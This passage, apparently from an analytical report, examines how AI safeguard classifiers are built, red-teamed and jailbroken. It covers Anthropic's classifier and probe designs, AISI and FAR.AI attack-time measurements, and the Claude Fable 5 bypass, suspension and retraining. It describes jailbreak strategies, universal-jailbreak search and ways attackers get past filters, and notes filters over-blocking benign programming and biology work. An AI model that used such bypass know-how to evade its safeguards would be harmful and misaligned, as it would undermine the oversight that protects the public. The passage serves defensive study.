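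These disguises also made Claude less competent. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to difficult science questions, and accuracy dropped from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filter this way may receive wrong instructions. The difference between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that somebody could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

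Anthropic's developers settled on an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the answer in its full context as Claude writes it. They needed no new training method, because they found that an ordinary input classifier already did the job well when given the whole exchange. It cost about 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers, because a larger model now had to read the answers.

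### Escalating only the suspicious exchanges

A cascade reduces the compute required. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which determines whether to block them. Since the small classifier never blocks anything itself, the operator can set its threshold for flagging very low without annoying users.

In the first cascade, the small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs

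$$\tfrac{1}{3}+0.1\times 1\approx 0.43$$

units on average, and over three quarters of that goes on the first stage. With a newer, more efficient large classifier as well, the total cost fell to less than a fifth of the single exchange classifier's.

The weak point of any scheme of this kind is an attack that looks harmless to the first stage. The developers set the first stage's threshold so that it would pass the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming on to the next stage, but a new kind of attack might still score below it.

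### Probes on the model's activations

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads the activations that Claude produces anyway while it works on an answer. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$p_t=\sigma(W\cdot a_t+b)$$

where $a_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, taken from every layer of the model, $W$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. This takes hardly any computation. For an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, over 20,000 times as many.

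The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them later turns to weapons. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to rate that paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful. The developers avoided this by averaging the raw scores over 16 tokens at a time and giving each position in an exchange the weight

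$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. Positions where the probe sees nothing wrong have very little weight, so it can treat a harmless opening as harmless even if the exchange turns bad later. A confident false alarm has a lot of weight, and the probe pays heavily for it.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a full classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked much better than either alone, and better than combining two ordinary classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate Claude's final answer more easily than its internal activity. The recorded exchanges don't test this, since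 they were a fixed set that nobody had adapted to the probe.

In use, the probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them. For those, the system takes a weighted average of the probe's raw score (55%) and the classifier's (45%), and refuses if the result is too high. It refuses about one in 110 escalated exchanges.

### Cost and robustness across four systems

Anthropic red-teamed all four designs in a similar way, again with eight questions about weapons. It called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got the model to answer more than five of the eight in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

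| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Cost relative to the first design | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 40-fold reduction in compute that Cunningham and colleagues report is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Relative to the first design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic says the remaining compute is roughly 1% of what it takes to run the model.

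The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic in December 2025, when the final system scored conversations without acting on its decisions. Anthropic presents this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The improvement appears smaller in the table, where the version of the first design that Anthropic rebuilt for this comparison refused only 0.073% of traffic, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. At 0.05%, a service with 100 million exchanges a day would still refuse 50,000 of them.

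These savings affect how well defenders can keep up with attackers. Howe and colleagues found that more adversarial training raised the compute an attacker needed less than proportionally, but they held the classifier's design fixed. Anthropic changed the design and got a filter that used far less compute and seemed at least as hard to beat.

It is less certain that the final system was harder to beat, because high-risk vulnerabilities were so rare. If it were as easy to break as the first, there would be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities in its share of the attempts. Pooling the three later systems gives stronger evidence. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first design, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in 20. Reading the whole exchange probably helped, but these numbers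 aren't enough to establish that adding the probe helped further. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, although many were small variations by the same person. The systems also guarded different versions of Claude, and Anthropic changed half of the questions partway through.

Successful attacks did not take steadily longer from one design to the next. Four attacks on the first design got answers to all eight questions, and the attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The one such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the final system took 30. These times are much longer than the 26 minutes it took to fool Redwood's final classifier, though Redwood's contractors had to get only one example past it at a time.

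### What counted as a break

Anthropic's red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and none of them got answers that were "comparable in detail to an undefended model" on all eight questions. An answer counted as "comparable" if it got half the score on the list of expected points.

The one high-risk vulnerability must have drawn answers to six or seven of the eight questions, since it worked on more than five but not all. It was a universal jailbreak by the definition that Cunningham and colleagues give early in their paper, which requires it to work on a majority of the questions in a subject. It did not meet the stricter test that they use for their main claim.

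Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it is most worried about novices, who would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one. In a simple model by Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 95% chance of completing a step with full instructions and a 50% chance with half the detail. If the filter lets through full instructions for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the rest, the chance of completing a 50-step process falls by a factor of about 100,000. For a ten-step process, the same assumptions give only about a tenfold reduction. The model also rules out second attempts, and the researchers acknowledge that real novices could recover from some failures by asking more questions.

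The criterion is much less suitable for someone who already knows most of the process and is missing one step. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, was disappointed that the original bounty had set a single universal jailbreak as its goal. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed worrying gaps. Attackers in that bounty did get substantive answers to some questions, which supports his view. For the later systems, Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many attacks got answers to between one and five questions. Anthropic had also cut the rewards for such attacks and raised the maximum to $35,000, which encouraged people to look for universal ones. We therefore can't tell from the single high-risk finding how often the final system gives one detailed answer.

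The criterion also leaves out an attacker who uses a different jailbreak for each question. In the public challenge, two people got past all eight questions this way and obtained the same answers as the team with the universal jailbreak, although it took them more work.

Who did the testing also matters. Anthropic trained the filters, wrote the questions, set the rewards and designed the grading, and everyone who wrote the second paper worked there. The attackers were outsiders who had signed up for a bounty. The main claim in one version of the abstract for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, on the website of the machine learning conference ICLR, is that in over 560,000 queries to the cascade without the probe, no attack got comparable answers to all eight questions. That was accurate for the bounty, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote to the full paper that experts outside the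 bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The footnote covers only the cascade. The paper doesn't say whether attackers of the same standard had tried and failed to break the final system. The paper reports that the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and FAR.AI attacked various versions, but it doesn't give their results.

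### Looking for misses after release

Anthropic has since added a way to find failures in conversations with real users. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction that the system adds after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to judge whether the conversation was harmful. The user doesn't see the result. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, these judgments don't block anything themselves, and Anthropic still relies on its existing safeguards for that.

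Since June 2026, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and Anthropic has used those findings to improve its other classifiers. This is closer to the adversarial training loop than most of the original training was, because the attacks come from people actually trying to misuse the model. But self-assessment covers many kinds of misuse, and Zhang and colleagues don't say that any of the missed cases involved weapons. Claude also makes the assessment after it has already answered, which is late for a high-stakes filter.

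On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of those it rated most urgent. It also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations. That may be acceptable for choosing which conversations to review, but it is 20 times the share of traffic that the final blocking system refused. The 78% and 94% figures rely on the stronger classifier's ratings, so they leave out any harmful conversations it missed.

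## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of deployed safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, was one of the government bodies that attacked Anthropic's filters. It also tests other companies' safeguards, so it can compare results across companies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of this work. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, though some jailbreaks had become much harder to find.

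### How the testers work

AISI calls an attack a universal jailbreak if it works on a range of malicious requests to the same model. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, compares such an attack in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) to a recipe that consistently gets harmful and accurate information out of a model over the many exchanges a harmful project would need. A single offensive reply doesn't count. AISI says the jailbreaks it found produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. That is a higher standard than in Anthropic's bounties, where an answer passed with half the detail.

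Companies let the institute test systems before release and then try to fix what it finds. OpenAI describes a collaboration that began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. The process is much like adversarial training, except that OpenAI can respond by changing a rule or another part of the system instead of retraining a classifier.

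The testers sometimes have far more access than an outsider would. According to OpenAI, the testers who attacked GPT-5.6 in 2026 could see the reasoning of the model that decides what to block, the exact wording of its policy, and the classifiers' decisions as they worked. Redwood's contractors had a similar advantage because they could see the injury classifier's score. The Institute's testers also have their own software. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four of them getting instructions for a biological weapon from an unnamed chatbot with a program that sent it thousands of prompts.

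### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI compared two leading systems, which it does not name, released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on the earlier system, while an expert attacking the later one took more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. Both attacks worked about equally well. AISI describes this as a roughly 40-fold increase in effort and expects a novice would need far longer than the expert. All the requests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

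A 40-fold increase is far more than the doubling that Redwood achieved, but the ten minutes exclude the time somebody else spent inventing the public attack. If that took five hours, the later system was only about 1.4 times as hard to break from scratch. The ten-minute figure is still relevant because real attackers can look up public attacks too, and a system that resists all of them is safer. That advantage can disappear quickly if somebody publishes the seven-hour attack, because the next person might then need only ten minutes to break the system until the company blocks the attack.

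Chance could also account for much of the difference. Suppose that a tester is equally likely to succeed at any moment, however long the search has already lasted. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average times needed to break two systems, the chance that the second search takes at least $r$ times as long as the first is

$$\frac{m_2}{m_2+r\,m_1}$$

For two equally robust systems and a ratio of 42, the formula gives 1 in 43. So the later system was probably harder to break, but the 95% interval for how much harder runs from about 1.1 to 1,600 times. The formula is only a rough guide, because looking up a known attack is not a random search. AISI also presents these two systems as an example of progress and says other systems improved much less.

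### Differences between subjects, companies and kinds of access

Davies gave approximate times for two other comparisons.

| What differed | Harder to break | Easier to break |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the requests, on the same model | 5 hours (biological misuse) | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) |
| Company, among recent models | 5 hours | 30 minutes |

The difference between subjects is the more informative of the two because both times are for the same model, so a general improvement in its abilities can't explain the 30-fold gap. Davies attributes the gap to companies' work on a narrow set of dangerous requests. AISI adds that some subjects are easier to defend because they have fewer harmless uses, so a company can block more requests without refusing many legitimate users. Coverage was uneven even within a defended subject, and some models answered certain malicious requests without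 any jailbreak.

Models with published weights are the hardest to protect. Anyone who has the weights can easily remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any separate filter, and the developer can't repair copies that other people are running. According to a summary published with Davies' talk, open models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones, but he doesn't give that figure in the talk itself. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for open protein models, but that further training by a user might undo it.

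Open models also limit how long a closed model's safeguards are useful. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, someone a closed model refuses to help could get similar help from an open one within months. AISI argues that the delay is still useful because it gives governments and companies time to prepare.

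More capable models were not much more robust. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2$ = 0.097). Howe and colleagues had found that larger chatbots resisted attacks better, but they tested only one model family. Differences in safeguards probably matter more between models from different companies. AISI also warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can converse in a form that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. Ball and colleagues' theorem about fast filters describes an extreme version of this problem.

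### What expert hours leave out

Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric", and it depends heavily on the attacker. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives some idea of how much the attacker's skill matters. FAR.AI combined publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks, then tried them on each of four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

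| Model | Random attacks that were universal jailbreaks | Expert-guided attacks that were universal jailbreaks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 6% | 77% | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 46% | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

In FAR.AI's tests, expert guidance made an attack about 12 times as likely to work on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. The same experts' attacks never worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, even on cyber requests. But AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests to GPT-5.6 in every round of its own tests, often within hours. AISI's testers had privileged access and could adapt their attacks to what they saw, whereas FAR.AI used a basic set of known techniques. FAR.AI says that passing its test doesn't make a model secure. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks broke most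 of the published defences they tried.

Attackers also improve. Davies said that his team had responded to every advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. So if two systems a year apart each take seven hours to break, the later one is probably more robust. But automation replaces some of the expert's time with computing power, which a count of expert hours leaves out. Testers could measure progress more reliably by attacking an old system again with their newest tools, much as Redwood included its baseline classifier in the final comparison.

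Even with an accurate time for the first success, a company could not tell how much harm to expect. A universal jailbreak can be reused, so seven hours of work spread over 100 forbidden questions comes to about four minutes per question, and anyone who receives a copy skips that work. A company that blocks a two-hour jailbreak the next day may be safer than one that leaves a seven-hour jailbreak working for a month. AISI lists faster repairs among the reasons for recent progress, but the time to find a jailbreak doesn't measure repair speed.

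AISI also cautions that the times in the 40-fold comparison show how long it took to get a model to comply with most requests, but don't establish that its answers were accurate or that a novice could use them.

### How much of the gain came from classifiers

AISI credits the progress to several changes that companies made at around the same time. They improved their models' safety training, added monitoring such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and put more effort into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. Because AISI attacks the whole system, its published times don't show how much each change contributed. To measure the classifiers' effect, the same testers would have to attack a system with its classifiers and then without them. If the time dropped from seven hours to one, most of the protection would depend on the classifiers.

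Developers' own tests suggest that classifiers do a lot to prevent biological misuse. On prompts from Anthropic's first bounty, the classifiers stopped far more harmful answers than Claude's safety training did. OpenAI reports that expert attackers could get GPT-5.5 itself to fail on biological requests, but that a separate classifier caught the most serious jailbreaks. Without help from the monitors, its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded safely to 94.3% of severe biological requests, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5.

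The classifiers seem to be weaker on cyberattacks than on biological threats. On difficult examples that OpenAI collected, GPT-5.6's monitoring system flagged 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones. Its miss rate was nearly four times as high on the cyber cases, though the two sets may not have been equally hard. This fits AISI's success with cyber jailbreaks and its view that subjects with many legitimate uses are harder to defend.

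Some of the most recent gains come from training the main model instead. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques.

Classifiers therefore probably account for much of the improvement in biology, but adversarial training's contribution is less clear. It played only a small part in Anthropic's first classifiers, and companies can block a jailbreak that AISI reports without making the classifier any better at recognising other attacks.

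### Tests of newer models in 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI published AISI's results for GPT-5.5. The testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but a configuration error in the version it supplied kept AISI from checking whether the final safeguards worked.

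The earlier seven-hour figure was for biology, so the similar six-hour figure for cyber requests doesn't show that progress has stopped. Six hours would be a large improvement if cyber requests were among those that took Davies' team ten minutes in 2025, but Davies did not say which subjects those requests covered.

GPT-5.6 followed in July. Before its release, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best one, the model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. AISI still got past the safeguards in every round of testing. Its jailbreaks appeared to leave the model as capable on public hacking tests, unlike the disguises that had made Claude worse at science questions. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak that AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

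OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview bases this claim on offline tests and on attacks by internal and external testers. It does not include an AISI measurement of how long an attack takes.

In December 2026, AISI published a test of the hacking ability of Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, both models broke into a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building. GPT-6.2 Astra did it in just over five hours without human help. AISI ran the test without the usual safeguards, so the result indicates how much an attacker could gain by bypassing them, but not how long bypassing them would take.

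## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government restricted who could use it, after researchers at Amazon got past the model's cyber safeguards. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the government had never before ordered an AI company to restrict one of its models. Anthropic retrained a classifier and brought the model back on 1 July. The episode raises the questions of how serious a failure must be before a company withdraws a filtered model, and how much retraining can repair.

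### What the filters guarded

Anthropic released the same model as Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work, while Fable 5 was for everyone. The model was very good at attacking software, and the filters had to keep that ability from the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, in a test on a version of the Firefox browser, the model without safeguards wrote a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for the older Claude Opus 4.8.

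Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained at launch that when a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, most interfaces pass it to Opus 4.8. After a false positive, the user therefore usually still gets an answer, though a worse one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that, according to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards came on in less than 5% of sessions on average.

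The cyber filter has the same two stages as the final version of Constitutional Classifiers, a probe followed by a language model, but its training was closer to adversarial training than theirs was. Anthropic's developers collected forbidden exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried them most, and then repeatedly added attacks generated by automated red-teamers. They gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools, because these make widespread abuse possible.

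Deciding what such a filter should block is hard because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are also part of a security tester's job, but Fable's filter is meant to block them until Anthropic can better verify who is asking. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models can already find. Benign uses include debugging and repairing known flaws. Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk dual-use requests and some benign ones as what it calls a safety margin, which works like a low threshold.

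### What testers had found before launch

Anthropic wrote a set of offensive tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Most testers used these tasks.

| Tester | Effort | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions, which sometimes worked for several steps of a longer task |
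| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier attack, and about five on another method | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one task | None |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

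Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the public bounty and most of the outside firms' work targeted Opus 4.8 behind very similar filters, not Fable. Bounty participants also couldn't automate their attacks or go back a step after a block, as a real attacker might.

Anthropic knew before the launch that a jailbreak could get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and AISI was still trying to extend it. (AISI cautioned that its results were interim and that its times shouldn't be compared with those for other models.) Anthropic released Fable anyway because it had never aimed for a filter without failures. It expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and it promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

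### From the launch to the order

Claims that users had got around the restrictions appeared within days, and the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) accepted them in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*. Anthropic disputed them. SecurityWeek reported that the company had examined one researcher's examples and said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic added that the classifiers are separate from the model, so overcoming the model's own refusals doesn't switch them off. Outsiders can't easily judge such claims because an answer that looks like a successful jailbreak may have come from the weaker fallback model.

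*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026), from the AI security vendor 0DIN, reports that 11 jailbreaks the company already knew about worked on Fable on its first day. 0DIN had found 91 that worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 that worked on Opus 4.7. An unnamed partner of Anthropic's had tried 30 public jailbreaks on harmful cyber requests to Fable, and none worked. The results may differ because the two tests used different attacks and requests. 0DIN has an interest in reporting weaknesses, but even its figures show a large improvement between models.

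The government acted on a different finding. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke by phone with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the administration then told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. The Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline, then imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export.

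Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the evidence until then had been verbal. The government had not published the order when lawyers examined it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so the reasoning behind the order is known mainly through Anthropic and the press.

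### What the Amazon researchers found

The next day, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) traced the order to a report from Amazon, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed on 30 June. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then tested other models on the same work. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work within the safety margin.

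Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, reached much the same view after Anthropic showed her the report. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. In an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quoted, she described the result as the model working as intended for defence, and said Anthropic wasn't paying her.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's results gave an attacker nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique itself, because the flaws the researchers applied it to turned out to be ones that other models could also find. Someone would have to try the technique on flaws that other models miss to learn whether it could unlock abilities unique to Fable. Anthropic says that it exposed no such abilities, but the evidence it published for this is the same comparison.

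### Narrow and universal jailbreaks as standards for release

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a model available to hundreds of millions of people. It said that if the government applied that standard to the whole industry, new releases would essentially stop. That prediction is probably right, because AISI had found universal jailbreaks, which are worse, in every system it had tested by the end of 2025. A rule against known narrow jailbreaks would also favour developers who test less, because they would find fewer of them.

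The alternative standard, that no universal jailbreak is known, has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Fable met this standard while AISI was still extending an attack that already worked on single questions. Anthropic wrote that someone would likely find universal jailbreaks eventually, so its case for releasing the model depended on how quickly it could detect and fix one.

Breadth is also an imperfect guide to harm. A jailbreak that works for only one kind of task could still find a serious, unknown flaw in software that millions of people use. Anthropic acknowledges this in the draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks that it wrote after the ban with help from industry partners. The scale adds up scores for four properties:

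- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

The total gives a level from 0 to 4. If the first score is zero, the level is 0 whatever the other three would have been. Raters can raise the final level but not lower it. One listed reason for raising it is a severe result from a narrow or unreliable technique.

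The first property makes severity depend on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak of the same model would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. By this reasoning, the Amazon finding would also score zero if the comparison with weaker models captured everything the technique could do. The scale would have given the government and Anthropic common terms in June, but they could still have disagreed about the first score, which determines whether the others count.

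### The retrained classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Someone who kept trying might still get past the classifier, but that would hardly matter in this case, because weaker models give the same answers.

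Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers agree that the safeguards are extraordinarily strong. But according to the Center for AI Safety, officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations, so outsiders have no independent account of what it tested.

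On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement in a letter dated 30 June, which Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

The repaired filter rejected harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, and users had already complained that the first one was too strict. A critic whom Willison (2026) quoted in mid-June had predicted something like this, arguing that removing the ability in question would make the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the technique and how much from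 a wider safety margin. To separate the two, testers would have to compare the old and new classifiers at thresholds that block the same share of harmless requests.

Anthropic had more success in reducing false positives in biology, where it had launched Fable with almost every question blocked. It spent several weeks rewriting the biology classifier's rules to explain in more detail what to allow, then retrained the classifier. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that fallbacks on biology questions had dropped by about 85% in testing. The new classifier still "generally" caught harmful and dual-use requests, but Anthropic published no miss rate. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

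No universal jailbreak of Fable 5 appears to have become public by December 2026. This is only modest evidence that none exists, because Anthropic invites researchers to report cyber jailbreaks privately through HackerOne, and anyone misusing one would have reason to keep it secret.

### Learning from one example of an attack

Repairs like this are meant to teach a classifier to stop a whole family of attacks from a few examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues tested this in *Rapid Response* (2024) with six published jailbreak strategies. They took one successful example of each strategy and had a language model write about 1,000 imitations aimed at other forbidden requests. They then retrained a filter on the imitations and on harmless messages, and set its threshold so that it refused no more than the original system. The retrained filter reduced the success of new attacks using the same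 strategies by 99.6% on average.

Peng and colleagues also tested an altered version of each strategy, to represent an attacker who changes the method after a repair. The success rate of these altered strategies fell by 93.6%, less than for the original strategies, and the difference matters if an attacker can keep trying. If an attack worked half the time before the repair, the original strategy would then work about once in 500 attempts and the altered one about once in 31. A simpler defence, which blocked messages matching certain text patterns, did well against the original strategies but much worse against the altered ones.

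More imitations improved the filter greatly, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly. This is good for defenders because imitations are easy to produce. But the altered attacks were a fixed set. Nobody searched for the variants that would best fool the retrained filter, whereas Tseng and colleagues searched for new attacks each time KataGo learned to defend against a trap. The 93.6% figure may therefore overstate how well the filter would work against a determined attacker.

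Later work has tried to keep filters up to date as attacks change:

- *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) retrained a detector every week on labels that the detector itself had assigned. Misses fell from 4% to 0.3%, with 0.1% of harmless messages flagged.
- *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) looks for messages unlike those in its training data and learns from them. An existing filter stopped as few as 12% of attacks of unfamiliar kinds. AdaptiveGuard stopped all of them within a median of two updates, though its accuracy score on familiar kinds of message was only 85% afterwards.
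- *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter in commercial use that searches live traffic for new methods and new kinds of harm, then rebalances its training data around its mistakes.

*JailbreaksOverTime* found that universal jailbreaks evolve slowly enough for weekly updates to work. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* reports faster change, with new variants appearing daily, while a team working by hand needs a few days to a couple of weeks for each threat and can handle only three or four a month. Both could be true if most new variants resemble old ones closely enough for a recently trained filter to catch them.

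If a detector that trains on its own labels confidently labels a new attack harmless, retraining will reinforce the mistake. *JailbreaksOverTime* therefore added a second check, which tests whether a suspicious message can make a model answer questions already known to be harmful. The check missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, many more than the retrained detector did, but it caught some that the detector missed.

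### When a repair comes too late

Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer could recognise a successful jailbreak after the answer had gone out, but not in time to stop it. Under that assumption, rapid response can't prevent the first success. If a working method then spreads, the number of harmful answers before the repair is roughly

$$N = 1 + u\,(d + r)$$

where $u$ is the number of further uses per day, $d$ is the number of days until the company notices, and $r$ is the number of days it needs for the repair. With 20 further uses a day, a company that takes one day to notice and one to repair allows 41 harmful answers. If the repair takes two weeks, it allows 301. If it repairs the filter in a day but takes a month to notice the attack, it allows 621.

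Detection was easy in Fable's case because the people who found the bypass reported it, which an attacker would not have done. Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days, despite customers' objections, partly to look for unreported attacks. It has also set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and says it will begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

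A company can also reduce $u$ to zero by switching the model off while it works on the repair, as Anthropic had to do in June. That stopped further use of the bypass, but it also stopped all harmless use of the model. The shutdown achieved very little because other models had the same weakness.

Fast repair is enough when the harm comes mainly from repetition. A jailbreak that helps people write scam messages does little damage on its first use, and stopping it within two days prevents most of the harm. Fast repair can also interrupt a long project. If someone needs a model's help with 50 steps over several weeks, updating the filter to recognise the jailbreak after the tenth step may stop them from finishing. Anthropic's emphasis on universal jailbreaks and long tasks makes most sense against such attackers.

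Retraining the filter after a failure is not enough when one answer has given the attacker what they were missing. In cybersecurity, the company can sometimes still prevent harm if it finds the conversation in which its model revealed an unknown flaw. It can then warn the software's maker, who may be able to fix the flaw before anyone exploits it. But if an expert learns the one missing step in making a biological weapon, they keep that knowledge after the filter is retrained, and the step can't be patched like a software flaw.
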